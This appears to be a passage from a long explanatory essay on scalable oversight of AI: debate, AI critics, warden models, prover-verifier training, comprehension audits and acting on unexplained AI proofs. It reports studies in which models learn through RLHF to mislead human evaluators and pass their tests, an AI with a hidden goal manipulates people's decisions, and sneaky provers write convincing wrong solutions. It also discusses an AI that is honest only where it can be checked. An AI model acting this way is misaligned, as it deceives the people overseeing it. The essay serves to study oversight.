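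Both ChatGPT and a version trained as a critic caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the specialised code libraries. The AI critics also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited the critic's review, the result was about as thorough as the original and contained fewer invented bugs, so they helped more by rejecting false alarms than by finding bugs.

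A second set of programs contained natural bugs, which raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's work. Raters preferred the trained critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on planted ones. The planted bugs were harder to find and more serious, but they weren't typical of ChatGPT's mistakes. Raters had caught all the natural bugs, so a test built from them leaves out any that nobody noticed. An overseer can't use either set to estimate how many unnoticed bugs remain.

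The critic found some flaws that raters had missed. When it raised a problem with an answer that a rater had called flawless, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without help, this happened only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had criticized, but they suggest that raters often called an answer flawless because they had missed a flaw.

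### One adviser or two

Researchers have tested debate mostly by comparing it with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. A judge who had not read a science fiction story chose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters had read the story and could quote short passages, which the judge knew were genuine.

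Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. A dishonest adviser fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the single-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, the adviser hid key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. In a debate, an opponent would have had good reason to quote that evidence.

In a quarter of the debates where judges chose the wrong answer, they had stopped after a single round, before either side could respond to the other. This is easy to prevent by requiring at least one more round after the opening statements, and another whenever the judge's opinion changes.

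When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers in 2023, and judges with a single adviser did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also repeated quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and improved its arguments by generating 16 at a time and keeping the one that seemed most persuasive. Human judges answered the same kind of question correctly 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with debate. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser did.

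These are some of the best results for any oversight procedure, but the single adviser is unusually bad because, unlike the AIs most people ask for help, it is instructed to mislead half the time. Michael and colleagues describe their comparison as a worst case, and the ten-point advantage shouldn't be taken as the benefit of adding a second AI to an ordinary, mostly honest one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already held mainstream or sceptical views, as people rarely do about an obscure science fiction story. The experiment covered 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Both groups judged more accurately with debate, though the mainstream group benefited more. Debate didn't always correct mistakes, but when mainstream judges started out wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence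 rose by 9.9% with debate, compared with 20.0% with a single adviser.

### After an AI has trained on human ratings

Training an AI on human ratings can also teach it what its judges overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after this training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long text and could consult the text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it.

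| What the AI trained on | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, scored by a model of human judgments on similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Text questions, scored by a model of chatbot users' preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, scored by two easy tests | 30% | 48% |

The AI's answers were barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%. They had only two answers to choose from, so even after reading the AI's argument they did worse than random guessing, which would have had an error rate of about 50%.

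In a pilot, the evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the AI for passing the two easiest tests available. It learned to write programs that failed on harder cases but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. The code also became more tangled, and evaluators who couldn't follow it had to rely on those tests.

The evaluators weren't being lazy. Those checking text used all three minutes both before and after the model's training, and those checking programs spent slightly longer afterwards. With more time they might have done much better, and the models were small and dated from 2023. But hurried ratings are common, and a company that relied on them here would have concluded that its AI was improving.

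The same experiment suggests that tests with planted flaws can be misleading. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary training. A judge or an AI critic could likewise catch every planted mistake but miss those that survived because earlier judges approved them. Researchers can make the test more realistic by planting copies of mistakes that judges have missed.

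### Warnings during a conversation

More recent work has tested people in conversations with an AI that is trying to influence them. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding assistant see, which business strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. For half the participants, a second AI, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings, but it couldn't block anything.

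The AI with a hidden goal got its way 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it was watching, so this result is encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a more capable system with a less capable one. The warden helped least with hiring, where the 19-percentage-point reduction could have been due to chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with the warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the AI was meant to help them reach. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes treated honest advice about expected returns as manipulation, even though the participants' stated aim was to earn as much as possible.

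Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. If only 10 in every 1,000 were, and everything else stayed the same, the warden would prevent about three or four bad decisions and deter people from about 85 good ones. Missing some of those 85 would do little harm. People who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it the files it needed, which may have been wiser anyway. But before adding a warning system, an overseer should compare the bad decisions it would prevent with the good ones it would deter, using a realistic estimate of how often the AI is likely to mislead anyone.

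Participants rated the warden's trustworthiness 3.9 out of 5 on average. The rating measures how they felt about the warden. They would have needed to know which warnings were false to judge whether it deserved that score.

### Using an AI as the judge

AI judges are faster and cheaper than human judges, but they were less accurate when Khan and colleagues tested both on the same kind of debates. The best AI judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 88% for people. With a single adviser instead of a debate, the AI judge scored 54%, barely better than guessing, while people scored 78%.

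The AI judges were also biased by which debater came first and tended to favour whoever wrote more. To limit these biases, Khan and colleagues had each debate judged twice, with the order reversed the second time, and set strict word limits. An overseer can take the same precautions with any AI judge, and should give little weight to a verdict that changes with the order.

An AI judge may also favour its own output over better work by a person. Swapping the order of the answers or limiting their length wouldn't correct this. A judge from a different company might help, but the overseer would still need to test it on pairs of answers where people have already established which is better.

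### Missing information and missing concepts

Most of the judges in these experiments lacked information. Someone who hasn't read a story can't say why a character left home, but can understand the answer as soon as a debater quotes the right paragraph. Many overseers will instead lack the concepts they need to understand the answer, and a quotation may not help them.

Suppose two AIs are debating whether a trial shows that a new drug works. One quotes a sentence from the report saying that 40% of the patients taking the drug dropped out before the end. A judge who knows some statistics will see that if the patients who left were the ones the drug wasn't helping, the results for those who stayed will look too good. A judge who has never come across this idea won't know what to do with the sentence. The other AI can truthfully reply that people drop out of trials all the time, and this judge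 may well side with whichever AI sounds more sensible.

The exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used come closer to this situation, since people had to learn what unfamiliar terms meant. But they were multiple-choice, and a definition or a fact was often enough to answer them. A newcomer would have to learn much more than that to reach the frontier of a difficult subject.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of gaps between judge and debater, using weaker AI models as judges in place of people. The tasks included mathematics, programming and logic as well as questions about texts. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and results on the other tasks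 were mixed. Weak models may not fail in the same ways as people, but these results are a good reason not to expect the 88% accuracy from the story debates on other kinds of question.

Researchers may make the problem easier without noticing. One reader of Cotra's proposal suggested simulating non-experts by taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time or hiding some of the facts. Such people are easy to find, but they already understand the concepts, so their success would show little about how a real newcomer would do.

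An overseer can test whether judges lack information or don't understand the subject by showing them all the relevant documents after their first verdicts, giving them plenty of time and asking again. If they now do about as well as experts, they lacked information, and a procedure that picks out the right evidence should help. If they still do badly, more evidence probably won't help, and someone will have to teach them the subject or find other judges.

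### Questions that no expert can answer

Sandwiching requires experts who know the answer or can at least recognise it, and there may be no such experts for the questions that matter most for scalable oversight. Planted flaws work for slightly harder questions, because a person who couldn't have written a program may still be able to break it in a way they can demonstrate. But people can plant only flaws they can think of. An AI could plant subtler ones, and somebody would then have to confirm that they were flaws.

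Cotra argues that the results may still carry over. If the same techniques let non-experts match experts in several subjects, and work for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason they should stop working once an AI becomes slightly better than the best human. This seems reasonable, but the argument is much weaker for an AI that relies on ideas no human has had, because none of the earlier tests would have included that kind of gap.

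Ansh, an AI safety researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing an oversight procedure in a related subject where people know the answers. Someone who wants an AI to do safety research might first test their procedure on the design of secure cryptographic systems, which may be just as hard but which people have studied for much longer. They could use the same AI they plan to rely on, so they wouldn't have to guess how a stronger model would behave. The subjects have to be similar. Ansh would expect success in cryptography to carry over to another branch of computer science more readily than to a question in ethics.

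The main weakness is that an AI could probably tell cryptography from safety research. If it wanted to deceive its overseers, it could be honest about cryptography, where they can check its answers, and dishonest about safety research, where they can't. To test for this, Ansh describes having one team produce copies of the AI that try to defeat the oversight procedure, while another team has to get good results from those copies anyway. If the procedure fails, the overseers learn something important and lose little. Success shows only that the procedure withstood the kinds of sabotage the first team managed to produce, on questions whose answers somebody could check.

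## Acquiring the understanding that is missing

More evidence rarely helps judges who lack a concept they need to understand the AI's answer. An overseer can look for a judge who has the concept, but if the answer is new enough, there may be no such person yet, and somebody will have to learn the concept first.

### Finding the lowest missing idea

In the trial discussed earlier, 40% of the patients taking a new drug dropped out. Suppose 100 patients took the drug and 100 took a dummy pill. Of the 60 who stayed on the drug, 45 recovered, which is 75%. No one on the dummy pill dropped out, and 50 recovered. An AI reports that the trial doesn't show that the drug works. An overseer who can't see why may be missing any of three ideas, each building on the one before.

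| Idea | Question that tests it | Answer from someone who has the idea |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. | "Most people who took this cold remedy were well in a fortnight. Does it work?" | Nobody can tell, because most colds go away by themselves. |
| Drawing lots makes the two groups alike. | "What could go wrong if patients chose their own treatment?" | The sickest might all choose the drug. |
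| Patients who leave can make the groups different again. | "If none of the 40 who left recovered, how did the drug do?" | 45 out of 100, which is worse than the dummy pill. |

The overseer should start with the highest row they get wrong, since the later ideas won't make sense without it. With a longer list, they can find that row faster by testing the middle idea first. If there are 15 ideas and each needs the one before, four questions are enough to find the first missing one, because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. But people can repeat an idea without understanding the ones it depends on, like the children who said the Earth was round and had an edge, so the questions have to make people use the idea.

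Overseers can't easily write such a list themselves, for the same reason that Wentworth's clients can't specify a job. An AI can draft the list by working backwards from its answer, identifying the ideas each step uses and the ideas those depend on, until it reaches ones the overseer already understands. The overseer can then test the list by learning everything on it. If they still can't follow a step, the list is incomplete.

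Software can trace exactly which earlier results each step of a formal proof uses, as Naskręcki does in *Native first-order arithmetic*. But the resulting record is a poor guide to what a reader should study, because it includes trivial facts and leaves out why anyone thought the approach might work.

Some recent guides to the Riemann hypothesis are closer to what a learner needs. Moujahid's *The Riemann Hypothesis* has five levels and lists what each requires, beginning with "nothing beyond multiplication". *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), which an AI wrote at a Yale biologist's request, starts with a sum readers can do by hand. It then introduces primes, complex numbers and the zeros of the zeta function before reaching the proof in its seventh chapter.

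The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that nobody can gain a deep understanding by passively absorbing an explanation, however good the teacher, and that people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

### Learning from chess and Go programs

The best evidence that people can learn from a system better than any of them comes from board games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players didn't have.

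The researchers took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that separated the two. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To test whether each pattern could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the pattern only if the weaker version then chose the stronger one's moves more often in new positions.

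Four of the world's leading grandmasters tried to learn what was left. They first chose moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's continuations, and finally chose moves in new positions with the same patterns. Nobody gave them an explanation in words. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each grandmaster saw only a dozen or so positions at each stage, so the smallest gain could be one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from guessing that strange moves would score well. And the researchers had already thrown out the patterns that a weaker program couldn't learn. The study suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it doesn't show how much.

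The evidence from Go covers many more people. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs of similar strength later became freely available. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by using a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves tried in earlier years.

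This study is observational, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed to the improvement. Players may also have memorised some of the programs' moves without knowing why they work. Still, an improvement this soon after decades of little change is hard to explain without the programs.

People have even learned to beat such a program. Researchers trained an AI to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and expose its weaknesses. The games showed that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, exploited this weakness to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. An overseer might likewise learn more from studying an AI's failures than its best answers.

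Most overseers are in a worse position than these players. The grandmasters had spent their lives learning the prerequisites and lacked only the last few ideas. Go players who misunderstand a lesson also tend to find out by losing, while someone who misunderstands an AI's safety research may not find out for years.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Developers can train the AI to write for the reader's current level of understanding instead of teaching the reader more. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game on school mathematics problems.

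A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, either of correct solutions in its "helpful" role or of wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled it, so the sneaky prover has to find better tricks and the helpful one has to write more clearly.

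As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and human contractors with little time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also produced a model skilled at writing convincing but incorrect solutions.

A model trained only to get the right answer improved in accuracy about twice as much as the helpful prover, but its solutions were harder for people to check than those of a less heavily trained model. If the overseer would have to discard answers that nobody can check, a less accurate model that writes clearly may be more useful.

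Later work has tried to avoid this trade-off by using two models. One solves the problem without regard for readability, and the other rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. But the rewritten argument may differ from the original, as the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did. Both methods also train on problems with known answers, so they are open to Kosoy's doubt that the AI will explain as well where nobody can judge it.

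### Two certified results

Simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false appeared within days of OpenAI's refutation in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported. Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true has taken longer. Proof checkers accepted Levent Alpöge's proof almost immediately, but Kevin Buzzard said afterwards, "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

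On the day of Alpöge's release, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Digesting a result here means turning it from something correct but opaque into something people can learn from.

The most digested of the three results was a proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. It came with a readable paper. The proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force ranked second. Its general strategy was clear, and experts had expected it, but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it consisted only of Lean code. All three had Lean versions, so the ranking doesn't reflect how certain the results are.

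That probably also explains much of the difference between the Riemann case and the Exponential Time Hypothesis case. OpenAI released a written argument there, which other researchers could simplify, while readers of the Riemann proof first had to find the argument in 17 million lines of code.

They made quick progress. By 30 November, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had directed several AI models in writing a 265-page exposition. He followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof that Luke Sernau had released. McBurnett counts about 300,000 lines of Lean in that version, not 76,000. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account with Claude, including a list of the steps still taken on trust. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack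 Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Bartosz Naskręcki drew a map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, which divides the argument into 14 components. They form three stages:

1. Several advanced parts of number theory combine to give a limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds at every point of long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
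2. If the zeta function had a zero whose real part was greater than ½, the zero would have an effect on those sums that the limit rules out. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left, and they must all lie on the line.

Naskręcki had a computer check the later stages separately, with the limit as an assumption. A reader who knows some complex analysis can therefore learn how the limit leads to the Riemann hypothesis without knowing where the limit comes from. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. The certificate covers that stage too, but Naskręcki checked only some of its components individually.

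Other maps are much rougher. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* automatically labels each of the 175,187 files with a field of mathematics, but these labels agree with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. Anyone using such a map to decide what to study should first check it against another source.

It isn't clear whether readers are missing new ideas or only a very wide knowledge of old ones. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, though he adds that he isn't a mathematician. Alpöge thinks the length of the argument shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. Both may be correct, since an AI can get by with old concepts where a person would need better ones.

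### The right proof

The first proof of a result is often a bad one to learn from. Suppose a computer adds the first ten odd numbers, from 1 to 19, and confirms that they total 100. This is a valid proof.

Three square tiles placed along two sides of a single tile, and round the corner between them, make a 2 × 2 square. Five more make a 3 × 3 square, and each odd number after that is exactly enough for the next border. So the first ten odd numbers make a 10 × 10 square, and the first thousand add up to a million. The tiles prove the same fact as the addition, but they also show why the total is a square and what it is in every other case.

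*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) calls the last stage of digestion "canonicalization", which follows after a proof has been found, verified, clearly explained and absorbed by other mathematicians. In this stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural form, connect it with related results, put it in textbooks and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the most valuable stage and the one that AI is least able to speed up. If AI speeds up only the early stages, unread proofs will pile up waiting for the later ones.

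What makes a proof "right" is hard to define. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests starting with the proof's length, not counting what the reader already knows. The proof with tiles is short because everybody knows what a square is. An AI can make a proof much longer by repeating an argument in slightly different forms instead of naming the idea and reusing it. A program could look for such repetitions and remove them, so an easier version may exist even if the AI didn't find it.

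Choosing names for concepts can be most of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his that took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was finding definitions that made the theorem easy to state.

A proof can also be too smooth. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and hurries past the most interesting ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of a struggle, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. If an AI removes these signs, the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from". An overseer can ask the AI which step took the most attempts and which plausible approaches failed. The AI may not report this history accurately, but a reader can at least try a reportedly failed approach and see whether it fails.

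### Does an unexplained proof count?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think AI has so far produced an answer but not yet a solution. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, share and use. In the past, nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, so a proof that was logical was nearly always intelligible too. Now a logical proof can exist without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both.

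*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that a proof normally lets people see for themselves that something is true. Tao has a similar practical rule that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a machine has verified it.

Others put more weight on the result. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Letovsky compares the complaints about insight to earlier reactions to chess programs and machine translation, when critics changed their definition of intelligence as soon as a machine met it. McBurnett expects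 AI to help with the explaining too, and cites the Riemann expositions as evidence.

This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof", and an overseer can avoid it by asking separately whether a result is true and whether anyone can explain it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof provides certainty. They also warn about the opposite failure, an argument that conveys a grand idea without establishing the result. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft was worse than that. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents found 293 false statements in it and showed that it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was supposed to prove.

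The rest of the disagreement is about future progress, for which De Toffoli and Duede say mathematicians need intelligible proofs. Yet within ten days of Alpöge's release, the company Axiom had extended his method to more functions. Its result still depends on three published theorems that it has not formalised. So an AI company can build on a proof before most mathematicians understand it, but it is less clear whether that is the kind of progress De Toffoli and Duede care about.

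Explanations don't always follow, either. Bessis once announced a theorem on a conference slide and hoped that a younger mathematician would write it up. Nobody did, and Bessis thinks that claiming the result had removed the incentive. In early September Tao (2026) worried that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances in the same way. The Riemann hypothesis attracted explainers because it is famous. Tao's essay mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs in a database of less famous problems, many of which no expert has even volunteered to check.

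Some mathematicians therefore want to change what earns credit. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes academic recognition for "motivated explanations", like that given for solving open problems. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, thinks anyone who proves a theorem already has a duty to explain it, including which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Knowing which steps are which would help an overseer in any field decide where to spend their time.

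### Auditing what people understand

A company can also make understanding a condition for going ahead. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed doing this for AI research through comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Most other audits test the work itself.

Approval is poor evidence that a reviewer understood what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects on GitHub, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. For changes with no detectable AI involvement, the share that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. For changes that showed signs of AI use, the rate was 36% of the early 2024 level. Better code could explain part of the decline,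 so the decline is a warning sign rather than a measurement of understanding.

An audit would work like this:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend long enough inside the company to learn how its systems work.
2. They follow its research and choose some pieces of work to audit. Some choices are random and others respond to warning signs.
3. They study the chosen work without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.
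4. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. The team can appeal.
6. After a fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures can cost a whole department its right to release anything.

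To pass, the team needs at least one person who can answer each question about the design, the code and the process. Somebody also has to show that they carefully considered the findings and their analysis. The team fails if it has one critical gap. The auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, so cramming before the audit shouldn't count.

Random audits catch widespread problems more easily than rare ones. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. If 1% would fail, it needs about 230 audits for even a 90% chance.

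Nobody has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature. Few people have the expertise to be auditors, and those who do may depend on the companies they would audit for access or income. "Adequate" understanding is also a matter of judgment, and a company under pressure to release a model might prefer auditors with low standards.

A deeper limitation is that the proposal has to exempt teams from explaining why their models behave as they do, beyond what the industry generally knows, because nobody fully understands this about large neural networks. A team could pass the audit by explaining very well how it trained a model and still have no idea whether the model would deceive its users. An audit can establish that people know what they did, but they may also understand their work perfectly well and be wrong about it.

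### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one works. When people rated themselves again, their ratings fell. They had mistaken being familiar with a device for knowing how it works, and realized this only when they tried to explain it.

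An AI that answers every question can keep people from learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school students doing mathematics exercises. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than students without one. On a later exam with no AI, they did 17% worse than those without the chatbot, but they didn't think they had learned less. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers raised exercise scores even more and didn't measurably lower exam scores. Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar result for programmers learning a new code library. AI help impaired their understanding without making them significantly faster on average.

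A better way to test whether people understand an explanation is to have them do something that the explanation didn't do for them. Asking them whether they understand it, or asking them to repeat it, is almost useless.

| Test | After the proof with tiles | After the lesson on drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a new case | What do the odd numbers from 21 to 39 add up to? | A course advertises that 90% of those who finish it find work. What else should you ask? |
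| Find a planted error | "3 + 5 + 7 + 9 is four odd numbers, so the total is 16." | "Equal numbers left both groups, so the departures can't have affected the result." |
| Say what a change would do | What if we add even numbers instead? | What if researchers trace the 40 patients who left and find that 30 recovered? |

Someone who remembers only that "odd numbers make squares" will accept 16 as the sum of 3 + 5 + 7 + 9. Someone who can picture the tiles will see that the total is 24, because the corner tile is missing from a 5 × 5 square. The same picture gives 20² − 10² = 300 for the odd numbers from 21 to 39, and a rectangle for the even numbers. Likewise, a person who has learned to distrust any trial with dropouts may keep objecting after researchers trace the missing patients. The objection would no longer apply, because researchers would then know that 75 of the 100 patients on the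 drug had recovered, compared with 50 on the dummy pill.

The tests should include enough cases to rule out luck. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, but a 50% chance of getting at least two out of three right. As in tests of judges, some of the material should contain no planted error. It helps to test people a few days later and without the AI, since they can often repeat what they have just read without being able to use it later.

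If an AI's answer is new enough, there may be nobody who knows enough to mark a test of whether people understand it. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes mark it. A reader who claims to understand a theorem can predict which conditions it needs, then have a computer search for counterexamples when one of them is removed. In science, the reader can predict the result of an experiment before anyone has run it. If people who have studied the AI's explanation predict no better than people who haven't, either they didn't learn what it had to teach or it had no useful content.

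## Deciding whether to act on an answer that is still not understood

Predictions can take years to test, and an overseer may have to decide whether to act before the results are in. A proof checker may have certified part of the answer, and careful judges may have accepted the rest, while nobody can explain why it is right. The overseer can still work out how sure they need to be before acting.

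### How sure is sure enough?

Let G be what the overseer gains by acting on a right answer, L what they lose by acting on a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. If doing nothing costs nothing, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose acting on an answer gains G if the answer is right and loses L if it is wrong. If G and L are both 1, the overseer should act whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. If G is 1 and L is 99, they need to be more than 99% sure that it is right.

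Doing nothing often causes harm. If the harm from waiting is C, the threshold falls to (L − C)/(G + L). With a C of 9, the threshold in the last example falls from 99% to 90%. An overseer who forgets about C will treat delay as the safe choice even while a patient is getting worse.

A small trial can lower the threshold much further if it shows whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI recommends a new chemical dose to a water company with 100 treatment plants. The right dose would save a little money (G = 1), but the wrong one could make customers ill (L = 99). Trying it at one plant divides both the gain and the loss by 100, so the threshold is still 99%. But if the trial shows whether the dose works, a success also leads to savings at the other plants. The gain is then about 1 and the loss 0.99, which puts the threshold just under 50%. If the plant can hold the treated water in a tank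 and test it before anyone drinks it, a failure wastes only that tank of water. If that loss is 0.01, the company should run the trial even if the AI has only a 1% chance of being right.

This works only if a bad dose causes noticeable harm during the trial. If it slowly corrodes the pipes over 20 years, the trial will look like a success, and the company will make the same mistake at all 100 plants.

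A high threshold also takes much more evidence to reach. An AI that is right half the time has about a 3% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly, so five correct answers are fair evidence that it is right more than half the time. An AI that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly, so someone who needs to be more than 99% sure, and has only a track record to go on, needs to see roughly 300 similar questions answered without a mistake.

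### Where the probability comes from

Some of the best track records come from questions where anyone can check the answer. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures for two public test cases. Someone who understands nothing about the attack can test such a key by signing a message with it and seeing whether the standard check accepts the signature.

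Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack needs 2^105 specially chosen messages (about 4 followed by 31 zeros), too many for anyone to test it by running it. The success against HAWK is some reason to believe the AES result, but forging HAWK signatures could not have exposed a mistake in the AES attack.

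Agreement among independent systems is also evidence that an answer is correct. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical approach, so the two results are unlikely to share a mistake.

A prediction that comes true is stronger evidence for a theory if the result was surprising. Say an overseer gives an AI's theory a 50% chance of being right, and the theory predicts some result for certain. If the result would have had a 10% chance of happening were the theory wrong, seeing it raises the theory's chance of being right to 91%. If that figure was 90% instead, seeing the result raises the theory's chance only to 53%.

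All this evidence weakens when the new question is unlike the old ones. An AI's good record may hold only for questions that people can check, as Dai feared with intuitions. Successful predictions support the parts of a theory that produced them, but other parts may still be wrong. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict eclipses quite well, but their theory would have been a poor guide to reaching Mars. On an unfamiliar question, models may also agree only because they all lack the same idea.

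### What we already do with human experts

People relied on answers they couldn't follow long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that this can be rational. I can have good reason to believe a bridge is safe without having any of the engineer's evidence, as long as I have good reason to think the engineer has it. Hardwig adds that thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational, since an amateur's investigation would probably go worse than an expert's. Experts also depend on each other. He cites a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

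In Hardwig's examples, somebody in the chain has the evidence, but with an AI's answer, it may be that nobody does. His argument can still apply if the overseer has good reason to think the AI's reasoning is sound, but that is harder to establish than it is for a human expert. We know roughly what an engineer had to learn to qualify and what would happen to one who faked a calculation, but we know much less about what an AI learned in training.

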